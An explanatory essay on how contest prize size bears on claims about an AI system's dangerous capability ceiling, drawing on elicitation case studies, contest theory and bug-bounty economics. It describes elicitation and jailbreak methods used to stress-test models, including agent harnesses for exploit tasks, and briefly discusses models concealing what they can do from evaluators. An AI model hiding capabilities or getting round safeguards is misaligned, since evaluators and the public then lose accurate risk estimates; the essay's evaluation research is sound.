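# How the Size of the Prize Pool Affects Estimates of an AI System's Dangerous Capability Ceiling

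## Capability ceilings, elicitation and prize contests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do things that would make severe harm easier to cause, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an amateur through producing a pathogen. AI developers, government institutes and independent research groups run these tests, mostly with their own staff, and developers use the results to decide what protections a model needs before release. Some evaluators also offer prize money to outsiders for the most dangerous thing they can get a system to do. A capability ceiling is the most that anyone can get a given AI system to do on a dangerous task with a stated amount of effort. A weak best entry or an unclaimed prize can look like evidence that this ceiling is low.

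A claim about an AI system's capability ceiling may depend on the prize pool, which is the total money a contest offers, however it is divided. A $5,000 contest and a $5 million contest would probably attract different people and different amounts of work, so failing to find a dangerous capability in the smaller one seems weaker evidence that the system lacks it. It is hard to say how much weaker, because no one appears to have run an AI capability contest with prizes of randomly varied size, which would be the most direct way to find out. The evidence instead comes from contest theory, experiments on pay and performance, the records of companies that pay people to report security flaws, a few AI contests, and tests in which evaluators measured their own spending.

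### What a test result establishes

Evaluators can seldom test the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks. For example, they can't ethically test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the usual forms of test: multiple-choice questions, open questions whose answers a human scores, practical tasks that the model attempts as an agent, and "uplift" trials, in which people try something difficult with the system's help. Evaluators compare the scores with a capability threshold, the level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm beyond what existing tools allow.

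The score depends on the testers as well as the model. Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a model, through better prompts, extra computation, further training or a better harness. The harness is the software that lets a model act, made up of its tools, its instructions and the loop that runs it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI performance, calls a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

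Success in a capability evaluation is stronger evidence than failure, a point central to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). A system that completes a task can do at least that much, so success gives a lower bound on its capability. A system that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed the prompt, tool or extra training that would have brought it out. Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled method for telling whether elicitation has reached its limit, so failure does not establish an upper bound on what the system can do.

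A developer that justifies releasing a model by arguing that it is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* replies that evaluations do give lower bounds "but the whole point is to upper-bound capabilities".

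A capability ceiling looks easier to establish when it is defined for a particular amount of effort. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, for misuse by people, evaluators need only consider what people could elicit. If evaluators could search better than any attacker, finding nothing would be informative. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations fall well short of this, and that evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not states. Google DeepMind similarly holds that elicitation should be comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out. The cautious rule would be to exceed the effort of the threat actor, meaning the kind of attacker considered in a risk assessment, described by skill, money and time. Google DeepMind considers that rule probably too conservative to be a good use of effort and leaves open how much elicitation is enough. A prize contest is one way to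 buy elicitation, so the practical question is whether a given sum buys as much searching as the attacker would do.

### Two early examples of missed capability

Results from 2024, on models long since replaced, showed how far elicitation can move a score. In April of that year, Meta published *CyberSecEval 2*, a suite of security tests for language models. One part covered buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than its allotted memory can hold, letting an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on this part. Meta's researchers concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt this area of attack and defence.

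Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, published a different result for the same model. They thought Meta's format was unrealistically hard because the model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string that would break the program, without writing out any reasoning. Their framework, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts, use a debugger and submit an answer for automatic checking, in up to 16 steps per attempt. With this framework, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with ten.

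The other well-known case is InterCode-CTF, a benchmark of 100 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school level. (In a capture-the-flag contest, each solved hacking challenge reveals a hidden string that proves the solution.) In 2023 its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) reached 92% with GPT-4o alone and 95% with o1-preview doing the planning, on the 85 tasks they considered solvable in their set-up. GPT-4o started at 30%, so its gain was larger than in the usual account, which is often given as a rise from 40% to 92% with one model in five weeks. That account follows Petrov and Volkov (2025), who credit the older GPT-4's 40% to GPT-4o in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*.

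Both teams also ran the old method with repeated attempts, which makes it possible to separate persistence from better technique:

| Test and model | Old method, one attempt | Old method, repeated attempts | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% in Meta's paper, 2% when Glazunov and Brand reran it | 20% with twenty attempts | 71% with one attempt, 100% with ten |
| InterCode-CTF, GPT-4o | 30% | 50% with ten attempts | 92% with five attempts |

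The new harness helped much more than repetition did. Every solution from the old buffer-overflow prompt was partial, and Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off at around 50% however often they ran it.

The gains were uneven across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, scored 21% after twenty attempts with Naptime and 19% after twenty with the old prompt. This may not be its real ceiling, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored low, at 26%, until Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. That sentence, which the first round of testing had missed, raised Flash's score to as much as 72%, a larger gain than many extra attempts produced. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve in the same way.

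There are reasons to be cautious about the size of these effects. Turtayev and colleagues suspected that some benchmark answers had leaked into the models' training data. When they told an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those were simple enough to solve in a turn or two. Glazunov and Brand stressed that solving isolated puzzles with a guaranteed bug is far from independent security research. A score of 100% shows that the earlier 5% badly underestimated performance on the test, but it is much weaker evidence of how useful the model would be to a real attacker.

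In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart suggested, as a very uncertain prediction, that better models might need less elicitation. The later evidence is mixed at best. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate the capabilities of AI agents, especially newer models. Lacking a debugger may matter less than it did, but a tight computing budget can still cause evaluators to miss much of what a model can do.

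### Why evaluators pay outsiders, and how

In both examples the higher score came from people outside the team that had published the lower one. Petrov and Volkov, who work at Palisade Research, which has run hacking contests for AI agents, conclude that evaluators should not rely on any single team's assumptions. Follow-up work may find more because knowledge has accumulated, because someone worked harder, or by luck, and each of these is a reason to use many teams. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) similarly argues that a third party with a better harness, more computing power or different intuitions can exceed whatever the developer's own tests found. Salaried testers may also have a conflict of interest when they examine their employer's product, as Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties* (2023) notes.

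However, outsiders are handicapped by limited access. In Barnett and Thiergart's best case for an informative evaluation, testers use things attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the means to train it further on the dangerous task. Entrants in a public contest usually get the same product as everyone else.

One way to pay outsiders is through a tournament, which rewards those who finish ahead of their rivals. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022, a panel chose 20 winners from 1,500 entries, and each winner received $500 in credits for the company's services. One researcher told Rethink Priorities that no submission had given OpenAI's staff a valuable update, and mainly blamed mistakes in the set-up. Rethink Priorities thought it plausible that bigger rewards would attract more skilled testers. A tournament normally produces a winner even when every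 entry is poor, so awarding a prize does not by itself show how dangerous a system is.

A bounty is a payment offered for each qualifying find, and it can go unclaimed. Rethink Priorities' preferred design would have an independent body define a dangerous level of capability and pay up to $1 million to anyone who demonstrated abilities beyond those the developers' partner testers had already revealed.

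In a paid commission, the organiser pays someone to complete an agreed piece of work. The evaluations bounty that AISI opened in late 2024 was, despite its name, mostly a commission. Applicants submitted designs for tests of autonomous AI capabilities, and staff chose which ones should go ahead. The chosen applicants received £2,000 for computing costs, built the test with feedback from AISI, and collected the full payment if it met the criteria. AISI expected to pay £100–200 per hour of development, or £3,000–15,000 for a successful task. It also offered to buy or license harnesses, because it considered good ones crucial for assessing the upper limits of what models can do.

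Effort is easier to estimate under some of these arrangements than others. At AISI's lower hourly rate, £3,000 pays for 30 hours of work, and at its higher rate, £15,000 pays for 75, so a reader can estimate the labour from the price. The $10,000 in credits that OpenAI awarded does not allow such an estimate, because the 1,500 entries might have taken ten minutes each or several days. A bounty that nobody claims may have attracted no serious attempt.

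### What a model can do and how well its safeguards hold

Prize contests can measure either a model's capability or the strength of its safeguards, and the two are easily confused. In capability contests, entrants try to get the strongest performance from a model on a difficult task. In safeguard contests, they look for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help it is able to give. Google DeepMind separates the two purposes by using capability evaluations to determine whether protections are necessary, and red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) to determine whether existing protections are sufficient.

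*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, separately scores hazardous knowledge, resistance to attack and the harmfulness of the answers a model does give, because no score determines the others. Knowledge alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to share it, while a high refusal rate understates the risk if the few harmful answers the model gives are usable.

Contests that test safeguards can still provide evidence about capability. If a jailbreak produces a working attack plan, the plan sets a lower bound on what the model can do. If every attempt ends in a refusal, the contest has hardly tested the model's ability, even if the prize was large. OpenAI avoids this problem in its evaluations by using a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds.

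The estimate also depends on whether the ceiling claim is about a deployed product or the underlying model. A claim about a product can reasonably count the safeguards as part of the system and include the effort needed to defeat them, but a claim about the model cannot. Google DeepMind points out that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can easily remove its safeguards by further training. A ceiling that relied on those safeguards would then no longer hold.

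### Where money could matter

Several steps separate the prize money from a claim about the capability ceiling. The money may influence who enters, and entrants decide how hard to try. Someone then draws a conclusion about the ceiling from the best result.

Rethink Priorities reports that traditional bug bounties attract roughly one participant per $50 of prize money. This is an average, so it does not show that adding $50 to a given pool would attract another participant. It also does not account for participants' skill. Ten thousand casual entrants might miss what one specialist would find, and the specialist is likely to have better-paid alternatives.

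Effort takes both human hours and computing, and someone has to pay for the computing. In March 2026 AISI found that each doubling of the computation a model could use per attempt raised its success rate on hacking tasks by about the same number of percentage points. An entrant who hopes to recover the cost of computing from the prize may stop earlier when the prize is small, even if they are enthusiastic.

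If each attempt has an independent chance p of finding the dangerous behaviour, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because entrants may all try the same idea, much like the repeated runs of Meta's original prompt. A larger prize pool may change the best result very little if it only pays for more of the same attempts, but it could change it a great deal if it attracts someone with a debugger and a better method.

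*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* recommends that developers publish capability results as lower bounds and describe how the capabilities were elicited. The same advice would suit contest organisers, whatever the size of the prize. Extra effort of the usual kind may not help if a model conceals what it can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that tests of behaviour give no upper bound unless the model cooperates, and that eliciting an uncooperative model harder does not change this, although changing the evaluator can. A bigger prize would therefore be worth paying in such cases only if it brought in people or tools able to notice differences in behaviour that earlier testers could not.

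## What contest theory predicts about prizes and effort

Economists first modelled contests to explain behaviour such as lobbying, where rivals spend money trying to win the same favour from a government. The same mathematics applies to prize contests. It assumes that contestants weigh a chance at the prize against the effort required, and it predicts how many people will enter and how hard they will try as the prize grows. Contestants in laboratory experiments often depart widely from these predictions, but the theory is still useful for estimating how much searching a given sum might buy and when a larger sum would buy little more.

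### A fixed number of contestants

The usual starting point is the Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, in which each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Suppose one contestant puts in effort worth x dollars, all contestants together put in X, and the prize is V. The contestant's expected profit is then V·x/X − x. One more dollar of effort raises expected winnings by V(X − x)/X², so it pays to keep working until that amount falls to one dollar. With n identical contestants, X = nx, and the solution is:

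- effort per contestant = (n − 1)V/n²
- total effort = (n − 1)V/n
- expected profit per contestant = V/n²

With a prize of $7,500 and six teams, each team puts in about $1,042 of effort, or about 21 hours at $50 an hour. Together they put in $6,250, or 125 hours. If the prize doubles and the number of teams stays the same, each team works twice as long.

Adding teams has a much weaker effect on total effort. Twenty teams competing for the same $7,500 would put in 143 hours in total, but only about seven hours each, which may be too little for a problem that needs sustained work by one team. As the number of teams grows, the value of their total effort approaches the prize but never exceeds it. A reader can therefore estimate the most work that money alone should have bought by dividing the prize pool by a plausible wage.

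That estimate assumes that effort strongly affects who wins. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, also covers contests in which the chance of winning depends on effort raised to some power ε. At ε = 1 this is the contest above, and at ε = 0 the winner is random. Total effort becomes ε(n − 1)V/n, so at ε = 1/2 the same prize produces half as much effort as at ε = 1. Erratic judging or a large element of luck could lower ε in a real contest.

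### Who decides to enter

In most prize contests the organiser does not fix the number of entrants. Suppose that taking part costs F, which covers reading the rules, setting up and giving up other uses of the time. People should enter as long as the expected profit V/n² exceeds F, so the number of entrants is √(V/F), rounded down. With F at $200 and work at $50 an hour, the predictions are:

| Prize | Entrants | Hours per entrant | Total hours |
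|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 6 | 21 | 125 |
| $30,000 | 12 | 46 | 550 |
| $750,000 | 61 | 242 | about 14,750 |

Quadrupling the prize doubles the number of entrants, and each works about twice as long. Total effort rises slightly faster than the prize.

The square-root rule holds only when ε is 1. When ε is one half, Corchón's general formula for entry predicts 19 entrants for the $7,500 prize and 75 for the $30,000 prize, with each entrant working a little under four hours in either case. The extra money would then attract many more entrants but almost no extra work from each, so it would be poorly spent if the organiser is looking for something that takes a week to find.

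Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, tested the entry rule on 102 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 50 rounds, each member of a six-person group chose between a safe 10 points and a contest for a prize, which was 50 points in some sessions and 200 in others. Those who entered bought tokens for one point each, and their chance of winning was their share of the tokens. Theory predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. In the second half of the sessions, the averages were 2.5 and 3.7, so entry rose with the prize but by less than predicted.

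Spending per entrant also rose less than predicted. In the last ten rounds, pairs competing for the small prize spent 41% more than theory predicts, down from a far larger excess in the early rounds, while groups of four competing for the large prize were within 3% of the prediction. Spending per entrant therefore roughly doubled between these two cases instead of tripling. This is a single experiment with small stakes. In the earlier experiments that Morgan and colleagues review, which fixed the number of contestants, average spending ranged from 68% to 356% of the theoretical level, so the hours in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

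### Unequal contestants and all-pay auctions

Entrants in a real contest differ in skill, and in theory the weaker ones may not try at all. Corchón's results imply that if two equally good specialists enter a Tullock contest, anyone who would need at least twice as much work to make the same progress should put in no effort. With six specialists, the cut-off falls to 20% more work. These cut-offs don't depend on the size of the prize. A bigger prize makes the specialists work harder, but it doesn't make the weaker contestants try, and if it attracts another specialist, more of them should give up.

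The effect is stronger in an all-pay auction, where the best entry always wins and the losers get nothing for their work. This is probably a closer match for contests with an objective score. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) models an entry's quality as skill multiplied by effort, and assumes contestants know only their own skill. Suppose six contestants compete for $7,500 and their skills are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Each contestant's equilibrium effort is (n − 1)/n × s^(n−1) × V, where n is the number of contestants, s is skill as a fraction of the maximum, and V is the prize. Someone at the very top would work for 125 hours, and someone in the middle for about four. The expected total effort is worth $6,250, the same as in the Tullock contest with six equal teams, but most of it comes from the most skilled contestants.

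A standard result is that when contestants know how good their rivals are, only the two strongest enter an all-pay auction. In *Crowdsourcing with Tullock Contests*, Luo, Kanhere and colleagues (2015) contrast this with the broad entry that Tullock contests attract. They conclude that all-pay auctions are better for getting the single best contribution and Tullock contests for getting a diverse pool of contributors. In *Crowdsourcing with All-Pay Auctions*, a field experiment on the Chinese crowdsourcing site Taskcn, strong users were significantly less likely to enter a task once someone had submitted a good solution. A live leaderboard may therefore discourage the people most likely to beat the leader.

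Contests also compete with each other for entrants. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (DiPalantino and Vojnovic, 2009) models a platform where users choose among many contests with different rewards, each of which works as an all-pay auction. In the model, participation rises with the logarithm of the reward, so every doubling of the prize adds the same number of participants. The more experienced the users were, the better the model fit data from Taskcn.

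The square-root and logarithmic rules can give similar results over a small range of prizes. In the example with a $200 entry cost, doubling the prize from $7,500 to $15,000 raises the number of entrants from six to eight under the square-root rule. A logarithmic rule that also adds two entrants per doubling would give about 19 entrants at $750,000, compared with 61 under the square-root rule. Data from a few small contests could not show which rule applies. The number of entrants may also understate the effect of a larger prize, because in DiPalantino and Vojnovic's equilibrium the most skilled users go to the contests with the highest rewards.

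### Rewards other than money

In the contest models discussed so far, prize money is the only reason to compete. In *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests*, Thach, Chan and colleagues (2026) let the value of winning include skill points or reputation as well as cash, and vary between contestants. Someone who breaks a well-known AI system might also win clients for a security company or satisfy their curiosity.

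Suppose these unpaid rewards are worth U to the winner. Each of n equal contestants then puts in effort of (n − 1)(V + U)/n², which is proportional to V + U. A 1% rise in V therefore raises effort by V/(V + U) per cent, and this ratio is the elasticity of effort with respect to the prize. It equals 1 when money is the only reward and approaches zero as money becomes a small part of the total reward.

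An elasticity of 0.2, for example, would imply that U = 4V. For a $7,500 prize, the unpaid rewards would be worth $30,000, and six teams would work 104 hours each instead of 21. These figures only illustrate the formula. A low elasticity could have other causes, such as contestants having no more free hours to give, so it is not enough on its own to estimate U.

The cause of a low elasticity matters a great deal when someone extrapolates from small prizes to large ones. Suppose an organiser measures an elasticity of 0.2 at $7,500 and wants to predict how much effort the same number of teams would make for $750,000. If the elasticity is constant, a hundredfold increase in the prize multiplies effort by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. If the low elasticity comes from a fixed $30,000 of unpaid rewards, V + U rises from $37,500 to $780,000 and effort grows about 21-fold. In that case, money looks unimportant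 at the small prize because the unpaid rewards are larger, but it would make up most of the total reward at the large one. U might also grow, since a very large prize would probably bring the winner more publicity.

Everyone who takes part may get some non-monetary rewards, such as enjoying the puzzle or learning from it, and these offset the entry cost F. If these rewards are worth more than F to someone, that person should enter whatever the prize is. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by the economist Roman Sheremeta in which people exerted real effort to win a prize worth nothing.

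A larger prize may also change who takes part, because people differ in what they gain from winning besides the cash. Suppose two security firms would each gain $20,000 in publicity from winning, while an equally skilled hobbyist would gain only the cash. Under the equilibrium condition that Thach and colleagues set out, the hobbyist competes only if the prize is worth more to them than half of what winning is worth to each firm. A $7,500 prize is too small, because winning would be worth $27,500 to each firm, and half of that is $13,750. The hobbyist starts competing when the prize passes $20,000. If the hobbyist has an idea that neither firm has thought of, their entry could matter more than the extra hours the firms put in for a larger prize.

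Contestants may put in more work than the prize is worth because they also expect large unpaid rewards. *Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) gives another explanation: total effort can exceed the prize if there are enough players and they are sufficiently overconfident. If contestants overrate their own productivity by a fixed factor, doubling the prize still doubles their effort, so the elasticity of effort with respect to the prize stays at 1. Fixed unpaid rewards push it below 1. Comparing effort across contests with different prizes could therefore separate the two explanations, which can't be done with total hours from one contest.

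### One prize or several

A contest can pay its whole pool to the winner or divide it. Chawla and colleagues prove that, in their all-pay setting, winner-takes-all is the best fixed division for an organiser who cares about the best entry, as in the search for a dangerous capability. The programming site TopCoder paid two thirds of the reward to the best entry and one third to the second, and under their theory, paying it all to the best entry would have produced a better winner. They also show that the best entry accounts for at least half of the total quality that all contestants produce, which limits how much work a contest wastes.

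The result depends on what an extra hour of work achieves. Chawla and colleagues, summarising earlier work by Moldovanu and Sela, report that a single prize also gives the highest total quality when quality rises in proportion to effort or faster, but not always when returns to effort diminish. It is not obvious which case applies to AI systems. A tester who keeps varying the same prompt probably faces diminishing returns, whereas one building a better harness may get nothing for the first 50 hours and a great deal after that.

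The best way to divide the prize money also depends on what people know about their own chances. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) reviews two theories in which people decide whether to enter but not how hard to work. If people know before entering how good their submission will be, a fixed number of equal prizes attracts the most participants and the best entries. If they learn this only after entering, a single prize does better. A specialist with a tested method is closer to the first case, and someone trying an unfamiliar system is closer to the second.

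Splitting one contest into several smaller ones, each with a share of the teams and the money, tends to reduce total effort. Six equal teams competing for $7,500 put in a total of 125 hours. If the organiser splits them into two contests of three teams, with $3,750 each, the total falls to 100 hours, and in three contests of two teams it falls to 75. Splitting can make sense when contestants are unequal, since amateurs who would give up against specialists may work hard against each other. Moldovanu and Sela found that when there are enough competitors, two divisions followed by a final between the winners produce the best single entry.

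### Searching for something nobody may find

A bounty for a particular dangerous behaviour, unlike a tournament, may have no winner, so the theory in *Crowdsearch* fits it better. The paper's examples include bug bounties. In its model, an organiser invites n people to look for an object. Each person has a private cost of searching and decides whether to search. Each searcher finds the object with probability q, and one of the finders, picked at random, receives the prize.

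In equilibrium, people search if their cost is below a threshold c\*. Someone at the threshold expects to break even, so c\* equals the prize multiplied by a searcher's chance of winning it. If F(c\*) is the share of people whose costs are below the threshold, the chance that someone finds the object is 1 − (1 − q·F(c\*))^n. A larger prize raises the threshold and therefore the chance of success. A single prize also gives a higher chance of success than several.

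Inviting more people is less reliable, because each of them expects more competition. In one example where most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, the chance of success falls from 31% with two people to 29% with four before rising again. Gersbach and colleagues show that this drop does not occur when the object is hard enough to find, which is probably the more relevant case for dangerous capabilities.

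A contest may fail however many people the organiser invites. Another of their examples, put in dollars, has a $10,000 prize, search costs spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500, and a one-in-two chance of success for each searcher. With ten people invited, the chance that someone succeeds is 48%. With a hundred it is 74%, and it levels off at just under 80% with more invitations, because on average only about three people find it worthwhile to search. If some people could search at no cost, or enjoyed it enough to cover their costs, success would become certain as the crowd grew.

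With an unlimited crowd, the same equations imply that doubling the prize to $20,000 raises the chance of success from 80% to 98%. Halving it to $5,000 reduces the chance to zero, because even the searcher with the lowest cost, working alone, would spend $2,500 for a 50% chance of winning $5,000, and so would expect no profit. To attract anyone, the prize must exceed the lowest search cost divided by q. If q were 1% instead of 50%, that threshold would be $250,000. Raising the prize further has diminishing returns. Gersbach and colleagues' formula for very large crowds implies that an organiser who valued the find at $1 million in the original example should offer only about $27,000, because that already gives a 99.5% chance of success.

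These calculations assume that the object exists, but people looking for a dangerous capability can't be sure it does. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has the capability should treat a $20,000 prize like a $10,000 prize for something that certainly exists. At 25%, the prize is worth only $5,000, which in this example is too little for anyone to search. A system with a reputation for being safe would therefore need a larger prize to attract the same amount of searching, even if the reputation is undeserved.

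### From effort to the best result

When contestants are trying for the highest score, extra effort counts only if it improves the best entry. How much it helps depends on the distribution of results, especially its upper tail, which determines how often an attempt turns out far better than usual.

Suppose first that attempts are independent and their scores have an exponential tail, meaning that scores become rarer by the same proportion with each additional point. If the average attempt scores 1, the expected best of n attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58. Each doubling of the number of attempts therefore adds about 0.69 to the expected best score, whether from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

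With a heavier tail, exceptional results are more common. Suppose that doubling a high score makes it only four times rarer. The expected best then grows roughly with the square root of n, so each doubling of attempts multiplies it by about 1.4 instead of adding a fixed amount. At the other extreme, scores may have a hard limit, as they do on a test where the most anyone can get is 100%. The table compares the expected best score in these two cases and the exponential one, with the average attempt scoring 1 in each:

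| Attempts | Scores spread evenly from 0 to 2 | Exponential tail | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 28.0 |

The exponential and heavier tails give almost the same best score after ten attempts, but after a thousand their best scores differ by a factor of nearly four. A small contest therefore provides little evidence about the best score in a much larger one, even if the organiser knows exactly how many attempts entrants made.

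Combining this with the elasticity gives a rough prediction of what a larger prize would do. Suppose an organiser multiplies the prize by 100. If the elasticity of effort is 1, the number of attempts also rises a hundredfold, which adds about 4.6 to the best score under the exponential tail and multiplies it by ten under the heavier one. If the elasticity is a constant 0.2, attempts rise only 2.5-fold, which adds 0.9 under the exponential tail and multiplies the best score by 1.6 under the heavier one. The same change in the prize could be nearly irrelevant or very important, depending on the elasticity and the shape of the tail, and neither is easy to observe.

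The shape of the tail also depends on the units. If the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential tail, the quantity itself has a heavy one. For example, if hacking tasks are measured by how long they would take a human expert, extra attempts could multiply the result. On a logarithmic scale, the same attempts would add a constant. It is worth checking which scale matches the harm before deciding that more effort would make little difference.

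More entrants may not produce proportionally more attempts. In *Search Contests* (2026), players draw results at random and choose when to stop. If drawing is free, enough rivals make everyone hold out for a better result. But if each draw has a cost, adding rivals eventually lowers everyone's standards towards zero as total spending approaches the prize. Attempts against an AI system are seldom free, because someone pays for the computing, so a crowded contest with a modest prize could produce many shallow entries.

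A better method can raise a team's best score more than many extra attempts. If scores have an exponential tail and average one point, adding one point to every attempt helps a team as much as making about 2.7 times as many attempts. Adding three points helps as much as making about 20 times as many. Repeating one method may help even less than this, because the attempts are not independent.

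## What an unclaimed prize proves

Contest theory uses the size of a prize to predict how much work it will attract. Computer security researchers have also worked backwards, inferring how hard a system is to break from whether anyone claims a reward. This argument is simple and partly right, and it shows fairly precisely what an organiser has to assume before treating an unclaimed prize as evidence of a capability ceiling.

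### Two bounds on the cost to break

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposes the cost to break as a measure of security that software buyers could compare. This is the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in a system. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief can't reuse the attack on ten or more victims.

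A claimed reward gives an upper bound on the cost to break a product. Suppose a company offers $5,000 for the first working attack on a product, and a tester sells the company one. A criminal could have bought the same attack from that tester for $5,000, so the cost to break is at most $5,000 and probably lower.

The lower bound takes more steps:

1. The company offers a fixed reward R for every distinct vulnerability.
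2. Anyone who believes they can find one for less than R expects a profit, so they look for it and report it.
3. The company fixes each reported flaw and keeps paying until the reports stop.
4. At that point nobody believes they can find another flaw for less than R, so the cost to break is at least R.

Schechter also considers testers who sell a flaw to someone else for less than R. The buyer could then profit by reporting it to the company, if the company accepts anonymous reports.

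The argument is weakest where it infers cost from belief. Its second step concerns what people believe they can find, but the cost to break depends on what finding a flaw would actually take. If the person who could find a flaw most cheaply doesn't realise it, the reward can go unclaimed even when it is well above the true cost.

### Raising the reward until someone claims it

A company that starts with a high reward may overpay for many easy flaws, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising the reward over time. The tester with the lowest cost would like to wait for a higher reward, but risks losing the sale once the reward exceeds the next-lowest tester's cost. If their costs are $3,000 and $8,000, the flaw should sell for an amount between the two. The reward paid could therefore overstate the lowest cost considerably when very few people have the relevant skill.

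Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that this is a Dutch auction in reverse, because the price rises until a seller accepts it instead of falling until a buyer does. After each sale, the reward returns to its starting level. In one example, it starts at $250 and reaches $1,018 after 32 days without a report, at which point it serves as an advertisement for the product.

The software company Pydantic offered a similar prize for breaking Monty, its tool for running code written by AI. According to the summary of Pydantic's *Hack Monty 2*, hackers broke the tool within 48 hours in April 2026. The company fixed the flaws and opened a second round with the reward doubled to $10,000.

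Ozment identifies several weaknesses in the auction, some of which make an unclaimed reward harder to interpret:

- Testers have to pay for learning the product and searching it, even if they find nothing, so a low opening reward may attract nobody.
- Testers may agree among themselves to hold back reports until the price rises.
- The company may plant a flaw and have an accomplice report it, which resets a reward that has grown too large.
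- If flaws are scattered so randomly that two testers rarely find the same one, a tester can wait without fear of being beaten, and the price no longer reveals much about cost.

The scheme also has practical problems. A tester can report a flaw and then sell it to criminals while the company is still working on a fix. The scheme can be expensive too, because a company that advertises a $20,000 reward must pay it for every new flaw, and a product's release often reveals many as customers use it in ways the testers did not.

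Ozment concedes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects transaction costs and risk, but considers this good enough for the purpose. That seems reasonable for comparing two products with similar reward schemes, where the distortions may roughly cancel, but not for using a single reward to make an absolute claim about what a system can do.

### What the argument shows about an AI system

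For an AI system, the equivalent of a break is getting it to do the dangerous thing. A lower bound on the cost of doing so is an upper bound on what the system can do for less, which is the kind of ceiling developers want to claim. For example, Anthropic's unclaimed $15,000 reward for a universal jailbreak might seem to show that finding one costs at least $15,000.

An unclaimed prize of R shows only that nobody who knew of the offer, could enter and was willing to sell expected to succeed for less than R. The system may still have the capability being tested.

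An attempt that costs c is worthwhile only if pR exceeds c, where R is the prize and p is the entrant's perceived chance of winning it. At a perceived chance of 10%, a $25,000 prize justifies at most $2,500 of work, which is 50 hours at $50 an hour or 10 hours for a specialist who charges $250 an hour.

An estimate of 10% is not especially pessimistic. An entrant might think there is a 50% chance that the dangerous behaviour exists, a 40% chance of finding it if it does, and a 50% chance of then being paid rather than beaten by a rival or rejected by the judges. Multiplying these gives 10%.

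Unlike an entrant, an attacker doesn't have to come first or satisfy a judge. Suppose the behaviour exists and each $2,500 attempt has a 40% chance of finding it. An attacker who can keep trying at the same odds should expect to spend $6,250 per success. The cost to break could therefore be little more than $6,250 even though a $25,000 prize went unclaimed. More generally, an unclaimed prize of R supports a lower bound on the cost to break of R multiplied by the entrant's perceived chance of payment and divided by the attacker's real chance of success.

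### Why a capable person might not claim the prize

Ozment notes that a company offering rewards doesn't know how many people are testing its product. An unclaimed prize looks the same to the public whether a thousand experts searched and failed or nobody looked. Ozment suggests giving testers a small benefit for registering in advance, so that the organiser can count them. AI contests could easily do this, although registration doesn't show how hard anyone worked.

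In July 2026, GitHub split its bug bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). There are good reasons to restrict entry, but an unclaimed reward in a private scheme provides no direct evidence about what people outside it could do.

A real find may go unpaid because it falls outside the rules. Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that buys and reports security flaws, describes a vulnerability in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that OpenAI reproduced but rejected as out of scope for its bounty. Zero Day Initiative wasn't seeking a reward, but an entrant who hears of such cases should lower their estimate of p. Ozment suggests having a trusted third party judge the reports and hold the prize money in escrow.

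If only the first report earns the prize, and four rival teams are equally likely to report first, a $25,000 prize has an expected value of $6,250 for each team before accounting for any other risk.

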